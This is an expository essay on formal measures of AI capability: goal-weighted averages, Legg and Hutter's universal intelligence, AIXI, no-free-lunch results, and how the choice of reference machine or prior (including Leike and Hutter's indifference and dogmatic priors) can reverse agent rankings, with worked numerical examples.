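# Measuring capability by averaging achievable value over a distribution of goals

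## Why average over goals, and the terms this needs

Researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed several formal measures of how capable an agent is, and of how much a situation allows an agent to do. In many of these, the designer picks a large collection of goals, scores success on each, and takes a weighted average. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the best-known version, which starts from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

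A single goal is not enough to measure capability, because success also depends on which goal was chosen. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would do superbly on a test made only of chess. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules were changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. A chess score cannot show this difference. Averaging over many goals removes most of the advantage a machine gets from happening to suit the test, but someone has to choose how much weight each goal gets.

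### Policies, rewards and value

At each turn, an agent sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a reward, a number that marks how good the current situation is. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after any history of observations and rewards, so for measurement, an agent is its policy. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the environment, and different reward functions over the same states represent different goals. Legg and Hutter treat the reward as part of the environment, so changing the goal changes the environment. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) keep the states and the moves between them fixed and vary only the reward function.

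An example environment has three states: a hall, a corridor and a garden. From the hall, the agent can stay or walk into the corridor. The corridor leads only to the garden, and the garden has no exit. One reward function gives 0.5 for each step in the hall, 0 in the corridor and 1 in the garden. An agent that starts in the hall collects 0.5 at every step if it stays there, or 0.5, then 0, then 1 at every later step if it leaves immediately.

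Which policy does better depends on how much later rewards count. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a factor between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, multiplied by 1 − γ to return it to the scale of a single reward. Staying in the hall then has value 0.5 whatever γ is. Walking has value 0.5(1 − γ) + γ², which is 0.46 at γ = 0.4 and 0.86 at γ = 0.9, with a tie at γ = 0.5. The optimal value is the highest value of any policy, so it is 0.5 at γ = 0.4 and 0.86 at γ = 0.9.

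The designer of the measure must therefore decide how to value early and late reward before choosing weights over goals. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the totals are about 90 and 36, and after 1,000 steps they are about 900 and 936. A fixed discount factor γ of 0.95 amounts to looking roughly 20 steps ahead, which is too short for some tasks. Legg and Hutter therefore drop γ and admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. This removes a free parameter, but the preference between early and late reward now depends on how each environment assigns its rewards.

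### The weighted average

With these terms the general form is short. For a policy π and goals g,

score(π) = Σ w(g) × value of π on g,

where the weights w(g) are never negative and normally add up to 1. The weights are the goal distribution, or prior over goals. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes the same thing as expected performance over an explicit distribution of tasks, under a fixed budget of computing and other resources, and concludes that no notion of generality is independent of that distribution. Averaging is itself a decision, since it lets brilliance on some goals make up for failure on others. Majumdar also defines a stricter score, the level that an agent reaches on all but a small fraction of tasks, where such compensation is much harder.

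The score can also describe a situation instead of an agent. Replacing the value of π on g with the optimal value of g from a state s gives an average of what could be achieved from s. POWER, the measure of Turner and colleagues, is a normalised version of this average. We can add a second goal to the small example, which gives 1 in the hall and 0 elsewhere, and set γ to 0.9. The optimal values on the two goals are then 0.86 and 1 from the hall, and 1 and 0 from the garden. With equal weights, the hall averages 0.93 and the garden 0.5. The hall has the higher average until the first goal carries about 88% of the weight.

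Agent scores can be much more sensitive. Suppose two agents have these values on three goals:

| Agent | Chess | Route planning | Translation | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| All-rounder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The all-rounder ranks first under equal weights, but putting slightly more weight on chess moves the specialist ahead. If the other two goals share the remaining weight equally, the ranking flips once the weight on chess passes about 0.385, compared with 0.333 under equal weights. An agent is guaranteed not to fall behind another, whatever the weights, only if it does at least as well on every goal. Most pairs of agents that anyone would want to compare don't meet this condition.

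### Why equal weights fail for a fixed agent

Weighting all goals equally is the natural way to avoid favouring any of them, but it is impossible with infinitely many goals, as Legg and Hutter (2007) note in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*. The weights would add up to infinity if they all had the same positive value, and to zero if they were all zero. Equal weights are possible with finitely many goals, but they can give every agent the same score.

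Suppose an agent chooses between a left and a right lever at each of two steps, and a separate fair coin flip decides whether each lever gives a reward of 1 or 0 at each step. The four flips make 16 equally weighted environments. An agent that always pulls left gets a total reward of 1 on average, since the left lever gives a reward in 8 of the 16 environments at each step. Another policy pulls left first, then repeats the lever if it gave a reward and switches if it did not. Its first pull is rewarded in 8 environments, and in 4 of those the left lever gives a reward again. In the other 8 the agent switches to the right lever, which gives a reward in 4. The total is 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 over 16 environments, so the average is again 1. No policy can do better or worse on average, because earlier flips carry no information about later ones. The same reasoning applies to any number of steps.

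This is a no-free-lunch argument. Wolpert and Macready proved the original theorem in 1997 for optimisation, the search for the highest value of an unknown function, assuming the searcher never tries the same point twice. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, explain that, as a consequence, an algorithm that climbs towards higher values finds the maximum no sooner, averaged over all functions, than one that heads downhill. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that when all functions in a set have equal weight, all algorithms tie on average exactly when the set includes every function made by reassigning a member's outputs to different inputs. They add that the problem classes people meet in practice are unlikely to have this property.

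*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) extends the result to measures of intelligence. Hibbard's environments are finite-state machines that never return to a state they have left, and all machines of the same size have equal weight. Every agent then scores exactly the average of the possible rewards. The proof pairs up machines that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. An agent behaves identically in both until it reaches that state, and it cannot come back to use what it learned there, so each possible reward occurs equally often. The result depends on the ban on returning, because otherwise an agent could find a state with a high reward and go back to it. Hibbard defends the ban by arguing from the second law of thermodynamics that the physical universe never repeats a state exactly. People still learn by treating new situations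 as similar to old ones, as Hibbard also observes, but similarity has no predictive use when all machines have equal weight.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) gives a similar result. Under its assumptions and a uniform prior over environments, each policy is the unique best one in an equal share of environments.

This shows that equal weighting is a strong assumption, not that general capability is an illusion. Everitt and colleagues note that almost all functions are close to random, so a uniform average is mostly an average over patternless problems. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the underlying assumption, that structured and random data are equally likely, "misguided", which seems right for any agent acting in the actual world. The collapse also depends on holding the policy fixed. If an agent could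 see the coin flips before choosing a lever, it would earn 1 at a step whenever either lever paid, which happens three quarters of the time. With only one lever, it would earn 1 half the time. A situation score can therefore differ between the two cases even with equal weights.

An agent score must weight some goals more than others, but the no-free-lunch argument doesn't establish which. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates this by counting functions. If a function maps n inputs to k possible outputs and a learner has seen its output on m inputs, then k^(n−m) functions still fit the data. With ten inputs, yes-or-no outputs and eight inputs seen, four functions remain. On each unseen input, two of them output yes and two output no. Useful inference needs an uneven prior, which people must choose because the theory doesn't specify one.

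### Weighting by program length

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight and measure simplicity by the length of a computer program. This measure relies on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program. Given a description of another machine and an input, it reproduces what that machine would do. There are infinitely many universal machines, so anyone measuring program length has to pick one, which is called the reference machine.

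The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A typical string of a trillion coin flips has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string prints it. Similarly, an environment is simple if a short program computes how it responds to actions.

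Legg and Hutter give an environment of complexity K the weight 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves the weight. The weights cannot add up to more than 1 provided that no program is the beginning of another. This is Kraft's inequality, which Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates with the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111, whose weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The weights can also be read as probabilities, because coin flips fed into the reference machine produce a particular program of length L with probability 2^(−L). A weighting that gives every computable environment some positive weight in this way is a universal prior, and universal intelligence is a policy's value summed over all computable environments with these weights.

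Legg and Hutter justify the preference for simplicity by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter think a test should, on average, reward agents for preferring 10. Everitt and colleagues argue instead that if some unknown program generated the problem, treating programs evenly is more natural than treating functions evenly, and that this leads to roughly the same weights. They also find that, under weak assumptions, no computable optimisation algorithm does much better than random search even with these weights.

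*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam as a motive for universal intelligence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, makes a more specific objection to prediction under a universal prior. The proof that such a predictor eventually succeeds on every computable pattern uses only the fact that each computable hypothesis has some positive weight. It doesn't depend on giving simpler hypotheses more weight, so many quite different weightings would give the same guarantee. Sterkenburg also shows that choosing among the universal priors of this theory is equivalent to choosing a universal machine.

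The usual reply to worries about that choice is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that every object's complexity on U is within c bits of its complexity on V. This is because some program q makes V simulate U. Putting q in front of the shortest program for an object on U gives a program for that object on V that is longer by the length of q. The same argument works in the other direction. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) explains the constant in programming terms as the length of an interpreter for one language written in another.

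For very long strings a fixed constant hardly matters, because the complexity per bit on the two machines converges. It can matter a great deal for weights over goals, where a gap of c bits in complexity becomes a factor of up to 2^c in weight. An interpreter of 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of ordinary text, allows a factor of about 10^301. For any given pair of machines, one constant covers every object, but the theorem sets no upper limit on c across all pairs. As Sterkenburg stresses, if the object is chosen first, a later choice of machines can make the difference as large as one likes. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build such a machine by copying an existing one but having it respond to some very short program by running a long program of the original. The long program's output is then simple on the new machine, so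 this method can reverse which of two strings is simpler.

Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for "reasonable" machines, but they concede that a new reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. Even a small change in program lengths can reverse the ranking of the two agents in the table. Suppose that on one machine the shortest programs for chess, route planning and translation are 2, 1 and 2 bits long. The weights are then 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the all-rounder leads by 0.525 to 0.45. On a second machine the lengths are 1, 2 and 2 bits. No length differs by more than one bit between the machines, but the specialist now leads by 0.60 to 0.525.

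## Universal intelligence, a score over all computable environments

Universal intelligence depends on several choices besides the weight 2^(−K), the first of which was how to define intelligence in words. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, based on what six published definitions had in common. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) listed some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They found that these usually describe intelligence as a property of an individual interacting with an environment, related to success at some goal, and dependent on how well the individual adapts to different goals and environments.

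Some of the 70 definitions fit less neatly. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", and a statement signed by 52 experts mentions reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter name no such capacities. They regard intelligence as the effect of having them, since an agent without them would do badly in some environments. They also leave out efficiency, which some AI researchers include. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human-level problem-solving would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their measure therefore depends on an agent's results, regardless of how it achieves them or how much computation it uses.

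### Building the formula

The formal version starts with the loop of actions, observations and rewards, where each reward is between 0 and 1. The agent is a rule giving the probability of each action after any history, and the environment is a rule giving the probability of each observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent learns this from the results and changes its guess.

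Legg and Hutter use rewards, as people do when training dogs, because they can't assume that every agent understands instructions. In a narrow sense every agent then has the same goal, to collect reward, but what earns the reward differs between environments. A single program determines both how the environment responds and what it rewards, so the average runs over goals and dynamics together, and there is no separate goal distribution to inspect or adjust. An environment gets little weight if either its goal or its dynamics are complex. The agent has to discover the task as well as perform it. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that animal research has the same difficulty, because a low score can mean that the animal never worked out what the experimenter wanted.

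The coin game could give rewards of 1 forever, which the bound of 1 on total reward rules out. With the bound, a policy's value is its expected total reward. Legg and Hutter also considered dividing the reward at step i by i², which makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, but they found the bound simpler. One objection is that the universe doesn't limit total reward. They reply that reward, like pain, is an interpretation of the state of the world. Strictly speaking, a third component would interpret the state and the bound would apply to that component, but they treat it as part of the environment for convenience.

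Legg and Hutter include only computable environments, because there are uncountably many probability rules of the required form and most have no finite description. A computable environment can still involve chance, since only its probabilities must be computable. A very short program can compute that a fair coin lands heads with probability one half, even though no program can print a typical endless sequence of flips. They argue that, as far as anyone knows, this restriction excludes no physical law.

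The weight 2^(−K) depends on how complex the environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. An environment can behave in elaborate ways and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so it gets a low weight even though it is trivially easy. Legg and Hutter want it this way because Occam's razor is about hypotheses, and an agent's hypotheses describe the environment. They also want to reward sensible choices over lucky ones. In their example, a questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?", and the player wins the note by saying yes. After 12 rounds any intelligent player says yes, but in round 13 that answer gets the player shot. A player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. A rule under which yes always wins has a shorter program than one with an exception at round 13, so the player who saw the pattern scores higher on average.

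The last step is to add everything up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the universal intelligence of policy π. The sum runs over all computable environments μ with bounded total reward, and V(π, μ) is the value of π in μ.

### A worked example with three environments

Suppose there are two buttons, up and down, and only three environments count. A correct press at step k earns 2^(−k), so the possible rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which total at most 1. Environment A rewards pressing up, and environment B rewards pressing down. Environment C, which Legg and Hutter also use, rewards pressing a different button from last time, so the first press earns nothing. The environments' complexities are made up for this example.

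The first policy, the alternator, presses up, down, up, down forever. The second, the learner, starts with up, then repeats its last button if that earned a reward and switches if it didn't.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Value of alternator | Value of learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: up | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1 |
| B: down | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| C: change button | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
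| Weighted sum | | | 0.240 | 0.333 |

In B the learner misses the first reward, which is half of the total, and collects the rest. In C it earns 1/4 at step 2, presses the same button again and gets nothing, switches and earns 1/16, and so on, for a total of 1/3. The alternator gets a perfect score in C, but C has little weight. The alternator would outscore the learner overall only if C weighed more than B plus twice A.

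The buttons work identically in all three environments, and only the rewards differ. In the formula, they are separate environments, each with its own program, though we would naturally call them three goals in one world.

### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter compare several agents to show that the score ranks them sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, except for agents that try to fail. Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight, due to its fairly long program, and chess moves earn little in other environments.

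A basic learner ranks above both. It keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, and it takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This lets it exploit some regularity in a great many environments, but not in environment C, where the right action depends on the previous action. A second agent, which bases its table on the last two steps, can handle C.

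Neither of these agents plans ahead, which matters in an environment that Legg and Hutter model on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom at step k earns 2^(−k)/16. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down at the next step earns 2^(−(k+1)). Climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for both steps, yet an agent that looks only at the next reward stays at the bottom. A third agent adds up its estimates of the next two rewards, so it climbs.

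The ranking is plausible, but the argument for it is informal. Legg and Hutter reason that the agent with the longer memory can learn anything the basic one can. It also has a larger table to fill, so it may learn more slowly in environments where one step of memory is enough, and the rewards it misses meanwhile lower its score. They concede that more complex agents are usually difficult to rank by theory.

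AIXI has the highest universal intelligence score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis with an initial weight of 2^(−K). After each observation and reward, it uses Bayes's rule to shift weight towards the environments that made those signals likely. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes this approach as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence with Occam's preference for simple ones. AIXI then calculates each possible action's expected reward from that point on, assuming that it continues to choose in the same way, and takes the action with the highest. It needs no special rule for exploring, because an action that is likely to reveal something useful has a higher expected reward for that reason (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*).

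An agent's universal intelligence equals its expected reward in a lottery over environments, as Legg and Hutter state in their 2006 paper. The lottery picks an environment with probability 2^(−K) and puts the agent there without telling it which one it is in. The weights add up to less than 1, so sometimes the lottery picks nothing and the agent gets no reward. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest expected reward in this lottery, so no other agent can score higher. This result is expected, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations.

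In the small example, the counterpart to AIXI is the policy with the highest overall score. It also starts with up, and keeps pressing up if that is rewarded. Otherwise it presses down at step 2, which is rewarded in both B and C, and again at step 3, which is rewarded only in B. The result at step 3 identifies the environment, so the policy can choose the rewarded action at every later step. It earns 3/8 in C, compared with the learner's 1/3, and scores 0.336 overall. It isn't the best policy in every environment, since always pressing down would earn twice as much in B.

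All this assumes that AIXI and the score use the same reference machine. If they use different ones, the score's weights don't match AIXI's initial beliefs, and Hibbard shows how another agent could then score higher than AIXI.

### The score is uncomputable

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly for the agents people want to compare. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires knowing which shorter programs ever finish, and no algorithm can decide that in general. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason.

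Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't also have to be a test, and they compare their definition with that of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, which no finite set of checks can confirm. Defining a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of checks would be worse, because someone could then construct a regular sequence that passes them all.

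This is a good defence of having an ideal definition, but any practical test still has to replace K with something computable. Legg and Hutter suggest Levin's Kt complexity or Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which both take account of a program's running time as well as its length. Such a replacement also changes the goal distribution. An environment with a short but extremely slow program is simple by K and complex by Kt, so it loses weight, and the ranking of agents can change with it. (Later researchers built a test by sampling environments.)

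Approximations to AIXI exist, and Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. But Genewein and colleagues consider such algorithms impractical, because the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains.

### Early rewards in simple environments count most

Hibbard points out that the weights over time and over environments can combine so that a lucky choice early in a simple environment adds more to the score than good choices in a very difficult one. Complex environments also take longer to learn, so if every environment spread its rewards over time in the same way, even the best agents would earn almost nothing in sufficiently complex ones.

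The worked example shows how large this effect can be. If only the learner's first press is changed, from up to down, it earns 1/2 in A and 1 in B, and its score falls from 0.333 to 0.271. This loss of 1/16 is 24 times the gap between the learner and the best possible policy, although the two versions of the learner are equally good at learning. A defender could say that starting with up isn't luck, because A is simpler than B and a good agent should bet on the simpler hypothesis. But the agent can only know which is simpler if it measures simplicity using the same reference machine as the score.

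Hibbard suggests weighting time differently in different environments. Legg and Hutter's formula already allows this, because each environment sets its own schedule of rewards within the bound. However, these schedules come from the environments' programs and aren't chosen to give agents a fair amount of time to learn. A program needs very little code to halve the reward at every step.

It isn't obvious what a better schedule would be. Measuring performance only after a long time would give agents a chance to learn, but as Hibbard also notes, learning quickly is part of intelligence.

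### Does Occam's razor justify the weights?

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* rejects the appeal to Occam's razor mainly because there is no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. "Simplicity" is also vague, and people differ enormously in what they mean by it. Some results in machine learning support a preference for simple models, but they justify it as a means to good predictions and don't assume that the truth is simple. The paper also questions why scientists should settle on a single hypothesis when they could report what follows from every plausible one. It instead lists the possible states of the world and rejects any action that another action beats or equals in all of them. It holds that no single way of choosing among the remaining actions is best.

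Two of these complaints are weaker against universal intelligence than against Occam's razor in general. AIXI doesn't settle on one hypothesis, because it keeps every environment that fits the evidence. Kolmogorov complexity is precise once someone chooses a reference machine, although it remains unclear which machine to choose.

The main complaint still stands, because Legg and Hutter don't provide that foundation. They mostly argue that people regard using Occam's razor as intelligent, and that IQ tests reward it. That may justify the weights as a convention about what to call intelligence, but it gives much less reason to read them as the probabilities of the environments an agent will meet.

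Hibbard adds that Occam's razor applies to answers, but the programs here are questions. A shorter answer is better, while a longer program is a harder question and arguably deserves more weight. Nobody can follow this suggestion fully, because the weights over infinitely many environments must eventually shrink towards zero. Hibbard's argument still explains why later researchers worried that trivial tasks dominate the score.

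### Behaviour, thinking and learning

Universal intelligence depends only on what an agent does. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter reply that any machine that succeeds in a huge range of environments has the ability they want to measure, whether it uses a clever algorithm or a lookup table. They give the same answer to critics who ask about understanding or consciousness, which matter to them only if they affect performance.

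This is reasonable for someone who needs a job done, but the score then gives little information about how an agent works. With finitely many possible signals, a finite table can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. Total reward is bounded, so nearly all of AIXI's score comes from some finite number of initial steps, and the table only has to list AIXI's choice after each history of up to that length. No real machine could hold such a table, but it shows that an agent could get a nearly perfect score without any reasoning during the test, even if its behaviour became useless as soon as the table ran out.

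Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses a smaller lookup table to argue that skill isn't intelligence. A program could store many situations from a video game, each with a good action, and respond to a new situation by copying the action from the most similar stored one. With unlimited training data, it could play any video game well while hardly generalising. Built-in knowledge can also produce skill with little generalisation, as it did for Deep Blue. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, measured over a stated range of tasks and adjusted for how much generalisation they require.

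Universal intelligence does capture part of this. The agent has to find out which environment it is in, and any reward it misses while learning lowers its score. Expert knowledge of one complicated game adds almost nothing to the score. But Chollet seems right that the score doesn't separate what an agent learns during the test from what it knew beforehand. The two versions of the learner differ only in their starting assumption, and the score counts that as a difference in intelligence.

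Chollet also rejects the idea of measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale, and names universal intelligence as an example. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. Chollet concludes that human intelligence, like human physical fitness, is broad but specialised, and that tests should cover tasks relevant to people. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid this focus on humans. Both positions involve a choice of goal distribution, which Chollet makes openly. In universal intelligence, much of that choice is made by choosing the reference machine.

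### How *From AGI to ASI* uses the score

Genewein and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that includes both Legg and Hutter, use universal intelligence to discuss what might follow human-level AI. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every domain of human interest. AIXI is at the far end of the scale. They illustrate the bar for ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

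They use the score to put intelligence on a continuum, and argue that nobody then needs to say exactly where AGI or ASI begins, as long as ASI scores significantly higher. They describe their use of the score as "not literal". They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison with a trained language model would give AIXI the same training data. This partly addresses Chollet's concern, because both systems would then have the same experience.

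They assign no score to a human, an AGI or an ASI, and they don't choose a reference machine. They accept that this choice may matter in practice, and mention that a different machine could shift weight towards more relevant tasks. They also raise the option of restricting the average to tasks of current and future human interest, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

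They define AGI and ASI by performance on tasks that people care about, but their scale, universal intelligence, weights tasks by program length. Nobody knows how high people would score under those weights. Legg and Hutter suggested in 2007 that the human brain is quite specialised, and that a person might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms. A system that overtook people at everything they value would be an ASI by the 2026 definition, but it wouldn't necessarily have a higher universal intelligence than a human.

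## How the choice of reference machine can reverse the scores

In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2011) showed that the universal intelligence measure is biased unless the reference machine is restricted in some way.

Someone who wants the score to depend mostly on chess can take any universal machine and build a new one with three rules. The one-bit program 1 runs the chess environment. A program that starts with between one and ten 0s followed by a 1 never produces anything. If a program starts with eleven 0s, the new machine removes them and runs the rest as the old machine would. The new machine is still universal because it can run everything the old one can. But chess now has a complexity of one bit and a weight of 1/2, while every old program is 11 bits longer. All other environments together weigh at most 2^(−11), or about 0.0005. An agent with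 a value of 0.9 in chess therefore scores at least 0.45, while an agent with a value of 0.3 in chess scores at most 0.1505, however good it is at everything else. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter placed near the bottom, would be near the top.

Hibbard used the same construction against AIXI. A finite table can list what AIXI would do in its first n steps. An environment can use this table to give AIXI no reward in those steps while giving some other agent the full reward, and we can choose a reference machine that assigns this environment half the weight. If most of the reward comes in the first n steps, the other agent can outscore AIXI.

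Leike and Hutter took this much further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), where they describe their results as "entirely negative". Hutter had invented AIXI and co-invented the score.

### Beliefs in the agent, weights in the score

This theory uses a universal prior both for AIXI's beliefs, which determine what AIXI does, and for the score's weights, which don't affect any agent's behaviour. AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only when the two priors are the same. Leike and Hutter ask what happens when they differ, either because someone builds AIXI with odd beliefs or because someone measures an ordinary AIXI with odd weights.

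Their setting differs from Legg and Hutter's in two ways that matter little for the argument. They discount rewards and rescale the total so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1, and they allow environments that may stop.

Most of the results rest on the mixing lemma. If you multiply all the weights of a universal prior by 0.01 and give the freed 0.99 to one environment of your choice, the result is again a universal prior. Every environment still has a positive weight, and the weights still add up to at most 1. A program can also still approximate the weights ever more closely from below, as the definition requires, because multiplying by fractions and adding them preserves this property. The same works for any other fractions that add up to at most 1. The lemma is almost trivial, but it shows how weak a condition universality is. A universal prior must give every environment some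 weight, but it can give 99% of the weight, or 99.9999%, to any one of them.

### A prior under which no action matters

The indifference prior applies to an agent with a finite lifetime, for which only the first m steps count. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine uses the first m bits of every program to alter the agent's actions, one bit per step. A 1 swaps the action for the other one, and a 0 leaves it unchanged (this operation is called XOR). The machine then runs the rest of the program on the altered actions.

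Every list of m switches has the same weight, so at each step the environment is equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1, whatever the agent did. The switches at different steps are independent, so the agent can't predict later ones from earlier ones. The agent's observations and rewards over its lifetime therefore have the same distribution under every policy, and every policy is optimal. With this prior, AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties, and a score that uses the prior is the same for all agents.

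Hibbard wondered in 2008 whether some universal machine would make all agents score almost equally. The obstacle to finding one was that Legg and Hutter's sum counts each environment once, weighted by its shortest program. The indifference prior avoids this by adding up the weights of all programs that produce the same observations, another standard way to get a universal prior from a machine.

The theorem fails if the agent lives longer than m steps, because its later actions have their normal effects. No program on the new machine is shorter than m bits, so for an agent that lives a million steps, the shortest program must be at least a million bits long. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machine unnatural. They add that prediction has a similar weakness, since a predictor allowed as many errors as the shortest program has bits can be wrong at all m steps if that program is longer than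 m bits.

### A prior that evidence never corrects

The dogmatic prior is more worrying because it needs no such strange machine. It starts with any computable policy, such as always pressing the up button, and an environment that behaves as the original universal prior would predict as long as the agent follows that policy. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 forever, an outcome Leike and Hutter call hell. Their new prior gives weight 1/2 to this environment and ε/2 to the original universal prior, where ε is a small number.

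With ε = 0.01 the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, so the threat has about 99% of the total and the original prior about 1%. If AIXI keeps pressing up, both predict the same rewards. If it presses down, the threat predicts only zero rewards, so even if the original prior predicts a perfect future with a value of 1, pressing down is worth at most 0.0099. AIXI therefore keeps pressing up whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It would accept a reward of 0.02 per step forever and never press down, even if the original prior predicted excellent rewards for doing so.

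Learning doesn't help, because Bayes's rule moves weight between hypotheses only when they gave different probabilities to what happened. While AIXI presses up, the two parts of the prior give the same probabilities to every observation and reward, so after a thousand steps the odds in favour of the threat are still 100 to 1. AIXI still learns as usual within the original prior, and it gets better at predicting what pressing up will bring. Only pressing down would test the threat, and a single positive reward afterwards would refute it. But AIXI presses down only if the future reward it expects from pressing up falls to about ε.

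This lets someone make AIXI imitate nearly any policy. Because of discounting, only a finite number of early steps matter much, and there are finitely many histories of that length. After each of them, the chosen policy still has positive expected reward under the original prior, so one can choose ε smaller than all of these expected rewards. AIXI then follows the policy throughout the steps that matter, and its value is as close as one likes to the policy's own value in every environment, including uncomputable ones. For an agent with a finite lifetime, the match is exact and the imitated policy doesn't have to be computable.

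In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each bit it gets wrong. A policy that gets every third bit right earns 1/3 on average. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy also earns 1/3, so it would lose to an agent that guesses at random. Likewise, AIXI choosing between slot machines could stay forever with any machine that pays out something.

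### What this does to the scores

Suppose first that the weights in the score are fixed and someone chooses AIXI's beliefs. A policy that minimises expected reward gets the lowest possible score. A lookup table can come arbitrarily close to that score, just as one can to AIXI's. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this lookup table then scores almost as low, even though it maximises expected reward by its own beliefs.

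Now suppose that AIXI's beliefs are fixed and someone chooses the weights on the environments. AIXI can press one of two buttons, up or down, and it presses up first. We add an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the first press is up, and 1 forever if it is down. The mixing lemma lets us give this environment a weight of 0.99 and multiply the old weights by ε = 0.01. The old scores in this table are made up.

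| Policy | Old score | Value in the new environment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, starting with up | 0.80 | 0 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 |
| Always down | 0.30 | 1 | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.993 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.500 |

AIXI scores at most 0.01, whatever its old score was, and every policy that starts with down scores at least 0.99. No deterministic policy scores in between. An AIXI built on the new machine would press down first and get the highest score again.

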